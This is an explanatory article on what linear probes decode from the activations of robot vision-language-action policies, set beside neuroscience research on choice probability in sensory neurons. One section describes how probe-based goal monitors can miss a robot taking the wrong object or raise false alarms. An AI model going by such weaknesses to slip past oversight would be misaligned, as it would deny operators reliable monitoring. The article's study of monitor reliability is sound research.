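# Telling Instructed Goals Apart from Perceptual State in Embodied Agent Representations

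## What is a decoded goal, and why can it mean several things?

A decoded goal is a label, such as "put the bowl on the stove", that a simple classifier assigns to a robot based on activity in the neural network controlling it. Researchers who study embodied agents (AI systems that act through a body) use these classifiers to find out what a network represents while the robot works, and some want to use them as safety monitors. The classifiers often get nearly perfect scores, but it is harder to tell what they have detected. In most robot training data, a given command always comes with the same scene, the target object in its usual place, and the arm's usual movement. A classifier that responds to the command, the scene, the object's position or the movement will therefore produce the right label.

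### From a command to a movement

Most of these robots run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, which has already learned from web data to connect pictures with text, and train it further to imitate demonstrations of robot tasks. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) gives the objective as maximising log π(a | o, ℓ), the log-probability the network assigns to the demonstrated actions a given the observation o and the instruction ℓ. Only the actions are scored, so if the images alone are enough to work out the task, a network that ignores the instruction can score as well as one that uses it.

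π0.5 is a policy (the robotics word for whatever chooses a robot's actions) from the company Physical Intelligence, and many of the experiments on decoded goals use it. Its design goes back to an earlier model. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, feed the network two or three camera images, the command and the angles of the robot's joints. Encoders convert these into tokens. A token is one slot in the input sequence: a piece of a word fills one slot, a patch of an image fills another, and each slot holds a long list of numbers. The sequence then passes through a stack of layers, in which every token's list changes according to what stands in the other slots. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, write this as zⁱ⁺¹ = zⁱ + fⁱ(zⁱ), where zⁱ is the activity at layer i and fⁱ is what the layer computes from it. Since each layer adds to the list and does not replace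 it, traces of the command and of the scene can sit side by side in the same numbers.

In π0.5, the image tokens and the instruction tokens exchange information in both directions, and the joint angles also enter as text tokens. The activity at the word "mug" may therefore carry information about the picture and the arm's position. Looking only at the instruction tokens does not isolate the instruction.

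The action expert, a separate and smaller set of weights, produces the movements. In π0, it has 300 million parameters, while the vision-language part has 3 billion. The action expert starts with random numbers in place of the next 50 actions and corrects them in ten small steps, each time using what the vision-language part has computed.

Other policies connect the parts differently. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) compares π0.5 with GR00T N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA. In π0.5, the action expert works alongside the vision-language part, layer by layer. In GR00T N1.7, the vision-language part encodes the picture and the command. The action part then draws on the result through dedicated layers, only some of which have access to the instruction tokens. OpenVLA, an older open model, has no action expert and produces its actions one token at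 a time, as a chatbot produces words.

A world-action model (WAM) also learns to predict how the scene will change. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) defines its output as future camera images and actions, whereas a VLA outputs only actions. The paper reserves the name for policies that still couple prediction to action while the robot is running. Others use it more loosely. Fast-WAM predicts video only during training, while LingBot-VA also predicts it during control (*Native Action-Prior Learning from Videos for World Action Models*, 2026), and *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests both as WAMs. Predicting the next frames presumably requires a fairly detailed encoding of the scene, so asking what a decoded goal reflects is at least as important for a WAM as for a VLA.

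### What a linear probe does

The classifier in all this work is a probe, which is trained to predict some property from a model's internal representations while the model itself stays frozen (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear version, which can only weight the numbers in a representation and add them up. For a single quantity, the probe computes φ(z) = w·z + b, where z is the activity at one layer, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. To choose among several classes, it computes one such score per class and picks the highest. The probe is kept linear because a powerful classifier might compute the property from other information in the activity, whereas a linear one can succeed only if the property is already present in an accessible form.

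Jiang and colleagues use ten simulated scenes, each containing six grocery items. For every item, they give the policy the command to pick it up and place it in the basket, which makes 60 combinations of scene and command. They run the network on each combination, average the activity over the instruction tokens at a given layer, and put every number on a common scale. They then fit the probe's weights by ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights, and choose the size of the penalty by cross-validation on the training examples. The score is the share of held-out examples for which the probe names the right item. There are ten different items, so guessing would score about 10%. The probes scored near 100%. Researchers call a variable decodable when a probe can predict it on examples that weren't used to fit the probe.

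Jiang and colleagues add that such a score does not establish that the policy uses the information. Probes can also decode much besides goals from these networks. Bhardwaj and colleagues decode how far a task has progressed. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) describes probes on all 33 hidden layers of OpenVLA for object and action states, such as whether the robot has grasped something. The networks also encode movement and the scene, and any of this information may correlate with the label.

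### Which goal?

The phrase "the robot's goal" is ambiguous. Suppose every training demonstration in one kitchen had the robot fetch a plate, and someone there now asks it for the mug. The *instructed goal* is the task or target given by the current command, here the mug. The *scene-favoured goal* is the task that training paired with the current scene, regardless of the command, here the plate. The *executed goal* is the one the robot actually pursues, which nobody can know until the arm moves. The *perceptual state* is what the network encodes about the current scene and the robot's own body, such as where the mug and plate are and whether the gripper is open. It is not a goal, but a probe may be able to predict one from it.

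Measuring the executed goal requires a rule. *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (Srivastava and Aqlan, 2026) uses a simulated scene with ten possible tasks, each with a condition the simulator can check. The executed task is the first one to meet its condition and hold it for five steps. If no task does so, the run counts as a stall.

They also train their probe on the executed goal, which seems right for a monitor because the robot's behaviour is what matters. But in their 352 ordinary runs, OpenVLA only ever completed the instructed task, and all 79 failures were stalls. No run was therefore labelled with a task other than the instructed one, so a probe that decoded the command would have fitted the labels just as well as one that decoded the coming behaviour.

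### Four kitchens

For example, a robot might learn four tasks in four kitchens, with only one task in each kitchen.

| Kitchen | Command | Where the object stands | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| White tiles | Put the mug in the sink | Back left | Long reach to the left |
| Green walls | Put the plate on the rack | Front right | Short reach to the right |
| Wooden counter | Put the pan on the stove | Back right | Long reach to the right |
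| Steel counter | Put the jar in the cupboard | Front left | Short reach to the left |

With 50 demonstrations per kitchen, a researcher trains a probe on 160 of the 200 and tests it on the other 40. The probe identifies the task correctly every time. The network may represent its instructions, but a probe would also score 100% if it had found only a trace of the wall colour, the object's usual position (only the mug is ever at the back left), or the movement the agent is preparing. The movement is closest to what people ordinarily mean by a goal, but even then the probe might be tracking a long reach to the left, which could serve many different purposes.

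Neither testing on held-out demonstrations nor collecting more of them can show whether a probe reads the command or the kitchen, because all the demonstrations come from the same four pairings. Let c be a code for the command, with a 1 in the place of the current task and 0 elsewhere, and let s be the same kind of code for the kitchen. In every demonstration, both equal the correct label y, so a probe that computes αc + (1 − α)s outputs y exactly for any α between 0 and 1. Ridge regression does not pick out the command from these equally accurate probes. If the two codes are equally strong in the network's activity, it splits the weight evenly between them. Now suppose the robot is in the white-tiled kitchen and is asked for the plate. The probe answers "plate" with α = 1 and "mug" with α = 0, and the even split gives a tie, although all three probes score perfectly on the demonstrations.

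Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, state the condition behind this in terms of conditional entropy. H(T | x) is the uncertainty about the task T that remains once one knows the cue x:

H(T | x) = −Σ p(t, x) log₂ p(t | x)

In the four kitchens the tasks are equally common, so before any cue the uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The command removes all of it, and so does a look at the kitchen. Chen and colleagues write that in the training data they study

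H(T | ℓ) ≈ 0 and H(T | s) ≈ 0,

where ℓ is the instruction and s the observed scene. Either cue is sufficient, and once one of them is known the other has next to nothing left to contribute.

Chen and colleagues are concerned more with the policy than the probe. The redundancy that makes it unclear which cue the probe uses was also present when the network learned to act. They contrast a grounded policy, which finds the object named in the instruction in the present scene and acts on it, with an idealised lookup policy, which matches the instruction to the nearest one from training and retrieves the movements that went with it. The two behave alike on the original demonstrations, but if someone moves the mug to the front right, the grounded policy reaches there and the lookup policy reaches to the back left. A policy could also look up movements by scene, and would then reach for the mug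 in the white-tiled kitchen whatever the instruction. So we don't know which cue the network relies on or which cue the probe relies on, and they may be different.

### The LIBERO suites

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a set of 130 simulated tasks for a robot arm. Each task has a written instruction, a checkable goal condition, and 50 demonstrations recorded by human operators. Robot researchers mostly use four suites of ten tasks, and each suite links the task to the scene in a different way.

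In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot always puts a bowl on a plate. There are two identical bowls on the table, and the instruction specifies one by its location. According to *AxisGuide* (2026), the demonstrations for each task place the target bowl near a typical region, so the bowl's position is correlated with the task almost by design. In LIBERO-Object, the robot picks up a different item in each task. Each scene that Jiang and colleagues list for this suite has six items, all within reach, but training pairs each scene with a single target. LIBERO-Long has longer, multi-stage tasks.

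LIBERO-Goal is the exception because its ten tasks share the same objects in the same arrangement and differ only in what the robot should do with them. An image of the scene before the arm moves therefore leaves the full log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of uncertainty about the task, which only the instruction can remove. For that reason, Chen and colleagues exclude this suite from their statement about the scene, and Srivastava and Aqlan chose it for their measurements.

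Even so, LIBERO-Goal removes only one of the confounds. The objects never change places, so an object's name still goes with its usual position. And although the scene doesn't reveal the goal at the start, a few seconds into a run the camera shows the gripper closing on the bowl. From then on, a probe could decode much of the goal from the image or the joint angles.

### What a monitor would miss

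This ambiguity is a practical problem for monitoring. Suppose an operator installs a probe that reports the robot's goal and raises an alarm whenever the report differs from the order. If the probe has learned to read the order, the two will always match, and no alarm will sound when the robot takes the mug instead of the plate it was told to take. Jiang and colleagues found that the newly requested object could be decoded almost without error from policies that mostly picked up the old one. A probe that has learned the scene instead raises a false alarm when the robot correctly does something new.

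A related fault appears when the instruction is a prohibition. Srivastava and Aqlan's probe gave much the same reading when they told OpenVLA not to do a task as when they told it to do that task. A monitor that compared this reading with the prohibition raised the alarm in all 95 runs in which the robot did the task anyway, but also in all 25 runs in which the robot completed nothing. The monitor therefore performed no better than a rule that raises the alarm whenever the instruction contains the word "not".

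## What did neuroscience learn from sensory neurons that predict decisions?

Neuroscientists faced a version of this problem long before researchers probed robot policies. Some neurons in a monkey's visual cortex fire more when dots on a screen move upwards. A monkey trained to report the direction usually answers "up" on the same trials, so the neurons' activity correlates with both the stimulus and the answer. Britten, Newsome and colleagues (1996), in *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons*, separated the two by comparing trials with the same stimulus but different answers. The neurons' activity still predicted the answers slightly better than chance. Researchers have disagreed ever since about whether such neurons help to cause the decision or receive a signal from it.

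### Choice probability

The recordings came from area MT, a region of visual cortex in which most neurons have a preferred direction of motion, the one that makes them fire most. Four macaques watched a patch of flickering dots for two seconds. A set share of the dots, known as the coherence, moved together in one of two opposite directions, while the rest appeared at random places. Each monkey then reported the direction by looking at one of two lights. The researchers fitted the display to each neuron, so that one of the two directions was the neuron's preferred direction.

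The monkeys made mistakes at low coherence, and at zero coherence they had to choose even though there was no right answer. The researchers could therefore sort trials with the same stimulus by the monkey's choice. With a robot, this would mean giving the same command in the same kitchen many times and comparing the runs that end differently.

*Choice probability* measures how well a neuron's activity predicts the monkey's choice when the stimulus is the same. It is the chance that the neuron fired more on a random trial where the monkey chose the neuron's preferred direction than on a random trial where the monkey chose the opposite direction.

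Suppose a neuron prefers upward motion and the monkey sees the same display eight times. When the monkey answers "up", the neuron fires 14, 17, 19 and 22 spikes. When it answers "down", the neuron fires 12, 15, 18 and 20. There are 16 ways to pair an "up" trial with a "down" trial, and the "up" trial has more spikes in 10 of them, so the choice probability is 10/16, or 0.625. (A tie would count as half.)

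This is also the area under a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. As a cut-off moves down through the spike counts, the curve plots the share of "up" trials at or above it against the share of "down" trials at or above it. Here the curve climbs by a quarter at 22, moves right by a quarter at 20, and keeps alternating down to 12. The area under it is ¼ × (¼ + ½ + ¾ + 1) = 0.625. A value of 0.5 means that the spike counts don't help in guessing the choice, and a value of 1 means that they allow a correct guess every time.

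Across 299 neurons, Britten and colleagues found an average choice probability of about 0.55. The typical neuron fired about 7% more when the monkey chose the neuron's preferred direction. This effect is small. Only about a quarter of the neurons showed a statistically significant effect individually, but most of those deviated in the expected direction.

The choice probability did not change detectably in 24 neurons tested both with dot patterns that varied between trials and with exactly the same pattern repeated on every trial. The researchers made this comparison because the display itself could have explained the link between the neuron's activity and the monkey's choice. Even at zero coherence, randomly placed dots may happen to contain a little more upward motion on some trials, which could push both the neuron and the monkey towards "up".

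They also made the neurons less useful for the task. When they moved the dots outside a neuron's receptive field, the part of the visual field to which it responds, its choice probability fell to slightly below chance (0.5). When they left the dots in place but turned the motion roughly at right angles to the neuron's preferred axis, its choice probability fell but stayed above chance. So neurons predicted the choice mainly when they carried information relevant to it, which a general change in alertness would not easily explain.

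### Noise that sways the decision

Britten and colleagues favoured a feedforward explanation, in which the sensory neurons influence the decision. A neuron's firing varies from trial to trial even when the stimulus stays the same. If later brain areas decide by comparing neurons that prefer "up" with neurons that prefer "down", a chance surplus of spikes in the "up" group will sometimes lead to an "up" decision.

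They cited the timing as evidence against a signal coming back from the decision. The difference in firing between the two choices appeared within about 50 milliseconds of the start of the response and stayed constant for the rest of the two seconds. They expected a signal from the decision to appear later and grow as the decision formed.

But the brain can average over many MT neurons, which should cancel their individual noise, so one neuron's random extra firing would hardly affect the result. The explanation therefore depends on *noise correlations*, which are trial-to-trial variations that neurons share when the stimulus is identical. If many "up" neurons fire too much on the same trial, averaging them does not remove the excess.

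To see how much difference this makes, suppose the brain averages n neurons, each with a variance of 1, and every pair has a noise correlation of c. The average is the decision variable, the continuous quantity that the brain compares with a threshold to reach a choice. Let ξ be the correlation between one neuron and this decision variable. The neuron's covariance with the average and the variance of the average are both (1 + (n − 1)c)/n, so

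ξ = √[(1 + (n − 1)c) / n].

If the noise is independent, c is 0 and ξ is 1/√n, which shrinks towards zero as the pool grows. Correlated noise keeps ξ at or above √c, however many neurons the brain averages.

Haefner and colleagues (2013), in *Inferring decoding strategies from choice probabilities in the presence of correlated variability*, derived the link between this correlation and choice probability. Chicharro, Panzeri and Haefner (2021), in *Stimulus-dependent relationships between behavioral choice and sensory neural responses*, give the approximation for weak correlations and equally common choices, which is

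CP ≈ 1/2 + (√2/π) ξ.

The factor √2/π is about 0.45, so the average choice probability of 0.55 in MT corresponds to a correlation of 0.05/0.45, or about 0.11, between a single neuron and the decision variable. Squaring this gives their shared variance, a little over 1%.

When the animal makes one choice more often than the other, Chicharro and colleagues multiply the second term by another factor, which is 1 for an even split and about 1.22 for a 90/10 split. The same neuron can therefore have a somewhat higher choice probability because the choices are uneven.

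### A neuron that the decision ignores

In the general version of the formula, each neuron has a readout weight, the amount by which the brain multiplies its activity when computing the decision variable. If w is the list of weights and Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances between neurons, then for neuron i

ξᵢ = (Σw)ᵢ / √(Σᵢᵢ wᵀΣw).

(Σw)ᵢ is the sum of neuron i's covariance with each neuron in the population, including itself, multiplied by that neuron's weight. Neuron i's own weight appears in only one term of this sum. A neuron with zero weight can therefore still have a large ξ if it shares noise with neurons that the brain does use.

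The table applies the formula to a pool of equally weighted neurons and to one neuron outside the pool. The outside neuron has zero weight, and its noise correlation with each pool member is the same as that between any two members.

| Neurons in the pool | Noise correlation | Choice probability, neuron in the pool | Choice probability, ignored neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.545 | 0.500 |
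| 100 | 0.15 | 0.679 | 0.670 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.505 | 0.500 |
| 10,000 | 0.15 | 0.674 | 0.674 |

The ignored neuron predicts the choice only at chance when noise is independent across neurons, but about as well as the neurons that produce the choice when the noise is modestly correlated. In the large pool, their scores differ by only about 0.0001, which is too small for any experiment to measure.

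The example gives values near 0.67, higher than the 0.55 in MT, because it is so simple. If the brain compares two opposed pools whose noise is unrelated, the value drops to about 0.62, and any noise that enters after the pooling lowers it further. Shadlen and colleagues built a more realistic simulation in 1996. *A micro-pool model for decision-related signals in visual cortical areas* (Parker, 2013) reports that noise correlations of 0.15 to 0.18, measured during the motion task, led to an estimated pool of 50 to 100 neurons. With realistic settings, the simulation could not reproduce the choice probabilities of 0.67 or more that some later studies reported. Parker considers this indirect evidence that something besides feedforward noise contributes to these values.

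Parker concludes that the size of a neuron's choice signal does not reliably show how much the neuron contributes to the decision, because that size depends mostly on how strongly the neuron correlates with the rest of the pool. Gu and colleagues also note in *Contribution of correlated noise and selective decoding to choice probability measurements* (2014) that neurons outside the decision process can show significant choice probabilities solely because they correlate with other neurons.

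In principle, one can solve the equation for the weights w using every neuron's choice probability and the full matrix Σ. Haefner and colleagues proposed inferring the brain's decoding strategy this way. But an experiment records only some of the neurons, and the solution gives the readout weights only if influence runs from the neurons to the decision.

The same reasoning applies to a probe on a robot policy. Activations that the action expert never uses may vary along with ones it does use, so a probe can predict the robot's target from the unused ones. Holding the scene and command fixed removes one source of confusion, but it does not solve this problem.

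### Signals from the decision

Nienborg and Cumming (2009), in *Decision-related activity in sensory neurons reflects more than a neuron's causal effect*, tested the feedforward explanation by measuring when the stimulus affected the choice. They trained two macaques to judge whether a disc of dots was nearer or farther than its surroundings. The disc's disparity, the small offset between the two eyes' images that gives an impression of depth, changed at random 96 times a second during each two-second trial. During the trials, they recorded from V2, the second stage of processing in the visual cortex.

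For each moment in the trial, the researchers compared the average disparity before "near" choices with the average before "far" choices. A large difference means the stimulus at that moment strongly affected the answer. The difference was largest early in the trial and then shrank substantially, so the monkeys relied mainly on what they saw near the start.

The neurons' average choice probability rose, levelled off after about half a second, and stayed there while the influence of the stimulus declined. If neurons predicted choices only because their noise feeds into the decision, choice probability should have fallen too, since noise late in the trial can have little effect if the monkey has largely stopped using the evidence.

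In 1996, Britten and colleagues treated a steady signal as evidence for the feedforward explanation, assuming that all the spikes in the two seconds counted about equally. Nienborg and Cumming also found a sustained signal, but they measured how the monkeys weighted the evidence over time, and given that weighting, the signal was evidence against a purely feedforward explanation.

Reward size provided another test of the feedforward account. The monkeys judged the disc more accurately when the reward was larger, which implies that they relied more on the stimulus. Choice probability should then have increased, but it decreased. Nienborg and Cumming suggest that a monkey starts a trial with an expectation, for example that the disc will be near. This expectation both raises the response of neurons that prefer near objects and makes the monkey more likely to answer "near". When the reward is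 large, the evidence overrides the expectation more often, so the correlation between the neurons' responses and the monkey's choices weakens.

The neurons also responded more strongly to the same disparities on trials that ended in their preferred choice. Their gain, the factor that scales a neuron's response, was about 16% higher on average in these trials, more than the feedforward scheme could explain. Attention alters the gain of sensory neurons in a similar way. The researchers concluded that a *feedback*, or top-down, signal contributed to the choice probabilities. They acknowledged that sufficiently complicated correlations with other neurons might explain the data without feedback, but even then choice probability would not measure a neuron's causal effect.

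Feedback may also produce the noise correlations on which the feedforward account depends. Bondy, Haefner and Cumming (2018), in *Feedback determines the structure of correlated variability in primary visual cortex*, recorded populations of neurons in V1, the first cortical area to receive most visual input, while macaques performed different orientation tasks with the same kind of stimulus. The pattern of correlations changed systematically with the task, whereas correlations caused by fixed wiring should have stayed the same. The researchers could not identify any component that remained fixed, and a model with a single modulatory input could describe the changes. A feedforward simulation that uses measured correlations may therefore already include the effects of feedback.

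A robot's camera gives it a simple form of feedback. If π0.5 starts twice from the same images and command but ends up with different objects, the difference must come from the action expert's random starting numbers. Once the camera shows the arm approaching one object, activity in the vision-language part also predicts the choice, even though the choice did not begin there.

### Both directions at once

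Feedforward and feedback influences can occur in the same trial. Wimmer, Compte and colleagues (2015), in *Sensory integration dynamics in a hierarchical network explains choice probabilities*, simulated a layer of sensory neurons connected in both directions with a layer that forms the decision. Early in a trial, noise in the sensory layer biases the decision. As the decision layer settles on an answer, new evidence affects it less, so the feedforward part of the choice probability declines. Meanwhile, the decision layer sends a growing signal back to the sensory neurons that favour its answer. The declining feedforward part and the growing feedback part add up to a sustained choice probability.

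The model reproduces both the monkeys' early use of evidence and the steady signal in their neurons. It also predicted how stable choice probabilities should be over time and how pairs of MT neurons should correlate. Urai and Murphy (2016), in a commentary on *Sensory integration dynamics in a hierarchical network explains choice probabilities*, report that Wimmer and colleagues found both predicted patterns in the original 1996 recordings. The agreement makes a mixture plausible but does not rule out other models.

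The feedback part also has difficulties. A monkey's previous choice often affects its next one, so past choices are a natural source of the expectations that Nienborg and Cumming proposed. If feedback comes directly from the decision variable, it should carry this influence back to the sensory neurons, and part of the choice probability should come from the previous trial. *Can Serial Dependencies in Choices and Neural Activity Explain Choice Probabilities?* (Lueckmann, Macke and Nienborg, 2018) tested for this effect in 75 of the V2 neurons from the 2009 experiment.

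The monkeys' recent history predicted their choices better than single V2 neurons did. But when the researchers removed the effects of that history from the spike counts, the choice probabilities hardly changed. They concluded that feedback either contributes less than previously thought or works in a more complicated way. If an expectation drives the signal in V2, it must come mostly from something other than the last trial.

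Feedback also seems to reach more neurons than the task requires. *Decision-related feedback in visual cortex lacks spatial selectivity* (2021) reports that the feedback does not selectively target neurons that cover the relevant part of the visual field. Noise correlations between the brain's two hemispheres could not explain the result. If the finding is right, a neuron can carry information about a choice even when it has nothing to contribute to that choice.

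### Why sensitivity does not settle the matter

The neurons' sensitivity provided another argument for the feedforward account. Britten and colleagues found that neurons that could detect weaker motion tended to have higher choice probabilities, which seemed to suggest that the brain relies more on its more sensitive neurons. The relationship was strong in two monkeys and absent in the other two.

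The mathematics partly supports this reading. Let f′ᵢ be the change in a neuron's average firing for a small change in the stimulus, and σᵢ the size of its noise. Its sensitivity is f′ᵢ/σᵢ. The best linear readout uses weights proportional to Σ⁻¹f′, which favour informative neurons while allowing for shared noise. When these weights are put into the general formula, Σ and Σ⁻¹ cancel, so ξᵢ is proportional to f′ᵢ/σᵢ. Chicharro and colleagues accordingly describe the choice probability's distance from chance as proportional to sensitivity when the weights are optimal.

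But feedback can produce the same relationship. *Task-induced neural covariability as a signature of approximate Bayesian learning and inference* (Lange and Haefner, 2022) assumes that sensory neurons represent the brain's beliefs about the world, which combine incoming evidence with expectations. Once an animal has learned a task, a stronger expectation of "up" changes these beliefs in much the same way as stronger evidence of upward motion, so it changes each neuron's firing roughly in proportion to f′ᵢ. If this expectation varies from trial to trial and also affects the answer, the more sensitive neurons will have higher choice probabilities, even though the signal travels from the decision towards the senses.

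The match between sensitivity and choice is therefore useful evidence that a neural signal relates to the task, but it cannot establish the direction of influence. Chicharro and colleagues show that the relation between ξ and choice probability holds for both feedforward and feedback signals, so it cannot establish the direction either.

### Signals too early for feedback

Researchers can limit the role of feedback by measuring activity that occurs before a decision about the stimulus can have formed. In *Readout and delayed transmission of initial afferent V1 activity in decisions*, Mohr and Kelly (2026) did this by using scalp electrodes to measure the C1 in 18 people. The C1 is a brief electrical response that occurs 70 to 90 milliseconds after a picture appears and mainly reflects the first wave of input to V1.

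Participants saw two groups of striped patches and had to indicate which had the higher contrast. The researchers made the task so hard that people were right only about 55% of the time, and set a deadline of either 400 or 600 milliseconds. They reasoned that a brief early signal should affect only responses of intermediate speed, because the fastest responses would come before the signal could have an effect, and later activity would dilute it in the slower ones.

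When the analysis accounted for the actual stimulus, the C1 predicted the choice for responses between roughly 230 and 400 milliseconds. A standing preference for one side could also have changed both the C1 and the choice, so the analysis included the previous choice and 13 other signals in the recordings that predicted choices, some of them present before the picture appeared. Adding the other signals did not weaken the relationship. Electrical activity associated with forming the decision began to build up at about 145 milliseconds, tens of milliseconds after the C1.

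The timing is good evidence that people can use the earliest cortical signals when they have to respond quickly. It does not rule out an expectation that formed before the picture appeared and that the electrodes missed. Scalp recordings also cannot show which V1 neurons contributed to the decision, and slower decisions may work differently. Some animal studies found that V1 activity was related to choice from the start of the V1 response, while others found the relationship only later or not at all.

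### Where the debate stands

Few of the recent studies treat choice probability as a direct measure of what a neuron contributes to a decision. Macke and Nienborg, in *Choice signals in sensory cortex*, list several possible causes of a correlation between a neuron's activity and a choice, including feedforward influence, feedback, a common input to both, and connections with other sensory neurons. Levi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sensory and Choice Responses in MT Distinct from Motion Encoding*, changed which parts of a trial monkeys relied on and found that a feedforward readout of motion could not explain some components of activity in MT, the area where the feedforward account began. Lange and Haefner call the extent of influence in each direction "largely an open question".

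The signal also varies between animals. Ziemba, Goris and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys*, trained two macaques to judge whether an image looked more like a natural texture or like noise. When the image was ambiguous, neurons in both V1 and V2 predicted one monkey's choices, but neurons in neither area predicted the other's. Recordings from the same animals during an orientation task showed that the choice signals were also unstable across tasks and had no consistent relation to sensitivity. The researchers concluded that such signals in early visual cortex are unlikely to directly reflect the formation of decisions.

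Parker more modestly treats the correlation as a minimum requirement, since a set of neurons whose activity is unrelated to choices is a poor candidate for a part in making them. But neurons can also contribute to a decision without showing a detectable correlation. In the table's pool of 10,000 neurons with independent noise, every neuron contributes to the decision and has a choice probability of only 0.505. Most recordings in the 1996 study were too short to detect a deviation from 0.5 ten times as large in a single neuron. Testing whether a decision depends on particular neurons requires changing their activity, for example by silencing them.

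## How have experiments on brains separated the task, the stimulus and the choice?

Choice probability separates the stimulus from the choice, but it does not isolate the task. The monkeys in those experiments always had the same task, so any neural signal for the task would have been present on every trial. To find such a signal, experimenters have to change the task while showing the animal the same stimulus.

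### The same dots under two rules

In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) trained two macaques to judge either the motion or the colour of a patch of dots. Each display mixed red and green dots, some of which drifted together in one of two directions. The shape and colour of the fixation point indicated which feature to judge, and the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. The strength of each feature varied at random, so motion and colour often indicated different targets, and the correct answer to the same display then depended on which feature the monkey had to judge.

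The researchers recorded from prefrontal cortex, in and around a region that helps to select eye movements. Single neurons responded to a mixture of the rule, the motion, the colour and the coming choice, so the researchers used regression to find the pattern of population activity associated with each variable. They treated the four patterns as axes at right angles to one another. Projecting the population's activity onto an axis estimates the corresponding variable, much as a linear probe does.

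A common theory held that the brain filters out the irrelevant feature before it reaches prefrontal cortex. The recordings did not fit this. Strong motion that the monkey was supposed to ignore moved the activity further along the motion axis than medium-strength motion that it was supposed to judge. Yet the ignored motion had almost no effect on the monkey's choices, while the relevant motion had a large one. A probe could therefore have decoded the motion whether or not the monkey was using it. (The colour results were equally clear in only one monkey. In the other, the pattern for colour closely resembled the pattern for choice.)

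To see how a circuit could represent an input without letting it affect the choice, Mante and colleagues trained an artificial recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, on a similar task. The network developed a line of nearly stable states running from one choice to the other. A burst of evidence pushes the activity off this line by some vector u. The activity then settles back onto the line, shifted along it by roughly s·u, where s is a "selection vector" that depends on the rule. Under the motion rule, s overlaps with the motion input and is almost perpendicular to the colour input, so colour evidence pushes the activity off the line but barely moves it towards a choice.

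The dots are the same under both rules, so they cannot explain a difference in neural activity between the rules. But the monkey also sees the cue, so a signal that distinguishes the motion rule from the colour rule may partly reflect the look of the fixation point. Giving each rule two cues that look different would help to separate the rule from the appearance of its cue. Robot commands pose a similar problem, because a probe may pick up a command's wording and not the task it describes.

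### Regressing on the stimulus and the choice together

When an animal is good at its task, the stimulus and the choice nearly always agree, and a neuron that follows one will seem to follow the other. Zaidel, DeAngelis and Angelaki (2017), in *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons*, separated them by fitting both at once. Their monkeys felt or saw themselves moving forward, slightly to the right or left, and reported which. For each neuron the researchers fitted

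firing rate = β₁ · heading + β₂ · choice + C,

where heading is the angle from straight ahead and choice is +1 for "right" and −1 for "left". They summarised each effect as a partial correlation, the correlation that remains between two variables after removing what a third can explain. For firing f and heading h, given choice c, it is

R(f, h | c) = (r_fh − r_fc r_hc) / √[(1 − r_fc²)(1 − r_hc²)],

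where each r is an ordinary correlation between the two variables in its subscript. The method needs trials on which the heading and the choice disagree, or on which the same heading led to different choices. If heading and choice were perfectly correlated, r_hc would be 1 and the formula would divide by zero. This would happen in the four kitchens with the command in place of the heading and the kitchen in place of the choice.

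The researchers compared two brain areas that respond to self-motion. Activity in MSTd, a neighbour of MT, mostly followed the heading, while activity in VIP, an area of parietal cortex, mostly followed the choice. Whether a VIP neuron fired more for rightward headings generally did not predict whether it fired more for rightward choices. Simple feedforward influence should make the two preferences match, so the researchers attributed the choice signals in VIP to feedback.

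Choice probability had hidden this mismatch. To compute it, researchers must first know which heading a neuron prefers, and they often infer this from its average firing during the task, which already includes the choice signal. Suppose a neuron fires half a spike less for every degree to the right, and also fires 5 spikes above its baseline before a "right" choice and 5 below before a "left" choice. At 6 degrees to the right, where the monkey chooses "right" 95% of the time, the heading lowers the firing by 3 spikes and the choice raises it by 4.5 on average. At 6 degrees to the left, the effects reverse. The neuron therefore appears to prefer rightward headings, although they lower its firing. Its choice probability is above 0.5, which makes the heading and choice signals seem to agree. When Zaidel and colleagues simulated 300 neurons with unrelated heading and choice signals, the average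 choice probability was 0.63.

Separate stimulus and choice signals can also coexist in a single population of neurons. Zhao, Yates and colleagues (2020), in *Stimulus-choice (mis)alignment in primate area MT*, recorded many MT neurons at once while macaques judged the overall direction of seven brief pulses of motion. They reduced the shared activity to four dimensions and rotated these so that the first contained nearly all the response to the pulses. They then used regression to remove the effect of the pulses and trained classifiers to predict the choice from the remaining activity on difficult trials. On held-out trials, the first dimension gave a choice probability of 0.546, and the other three together gave 0.591.

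If the brain read MT optimally, there would be no choice signal outside the stimulus dimension. The choice signal found there could mean that the brain also reads irrelevant noise, or that the decision feeds back into MT along directions that don't disturb the representation of motion. Most of this signal built up late and peaked around the end of the motion, which suggests feedback. However, a classifier trained on the early part of the trial predicted the choice equally well throughout, perhaps because the monkey already favoured one answer.

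### When the animal gets it wrong

Error trials let researchers separate stimulus from choice without regression, because the animal's choice doesn't match the one the stimulus calls for. Bale, Bitzidou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequence Learning Induces Selectivity to Multiple Task Parameters in Mouse Somatosensory Cortex*, trained mice to lick for water after one sequence of whisker vibrations and to withhold licking after the same sequence with its two middle segments swapped. Mice could lick or not lick after either sequence, which gives four possible outcomes.

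| | Mouse licks | Mouse does not lick |
|---|---|---|
| Target sequence | Hit | Miss |
| Other sequence | False alarm | Correct rejection |

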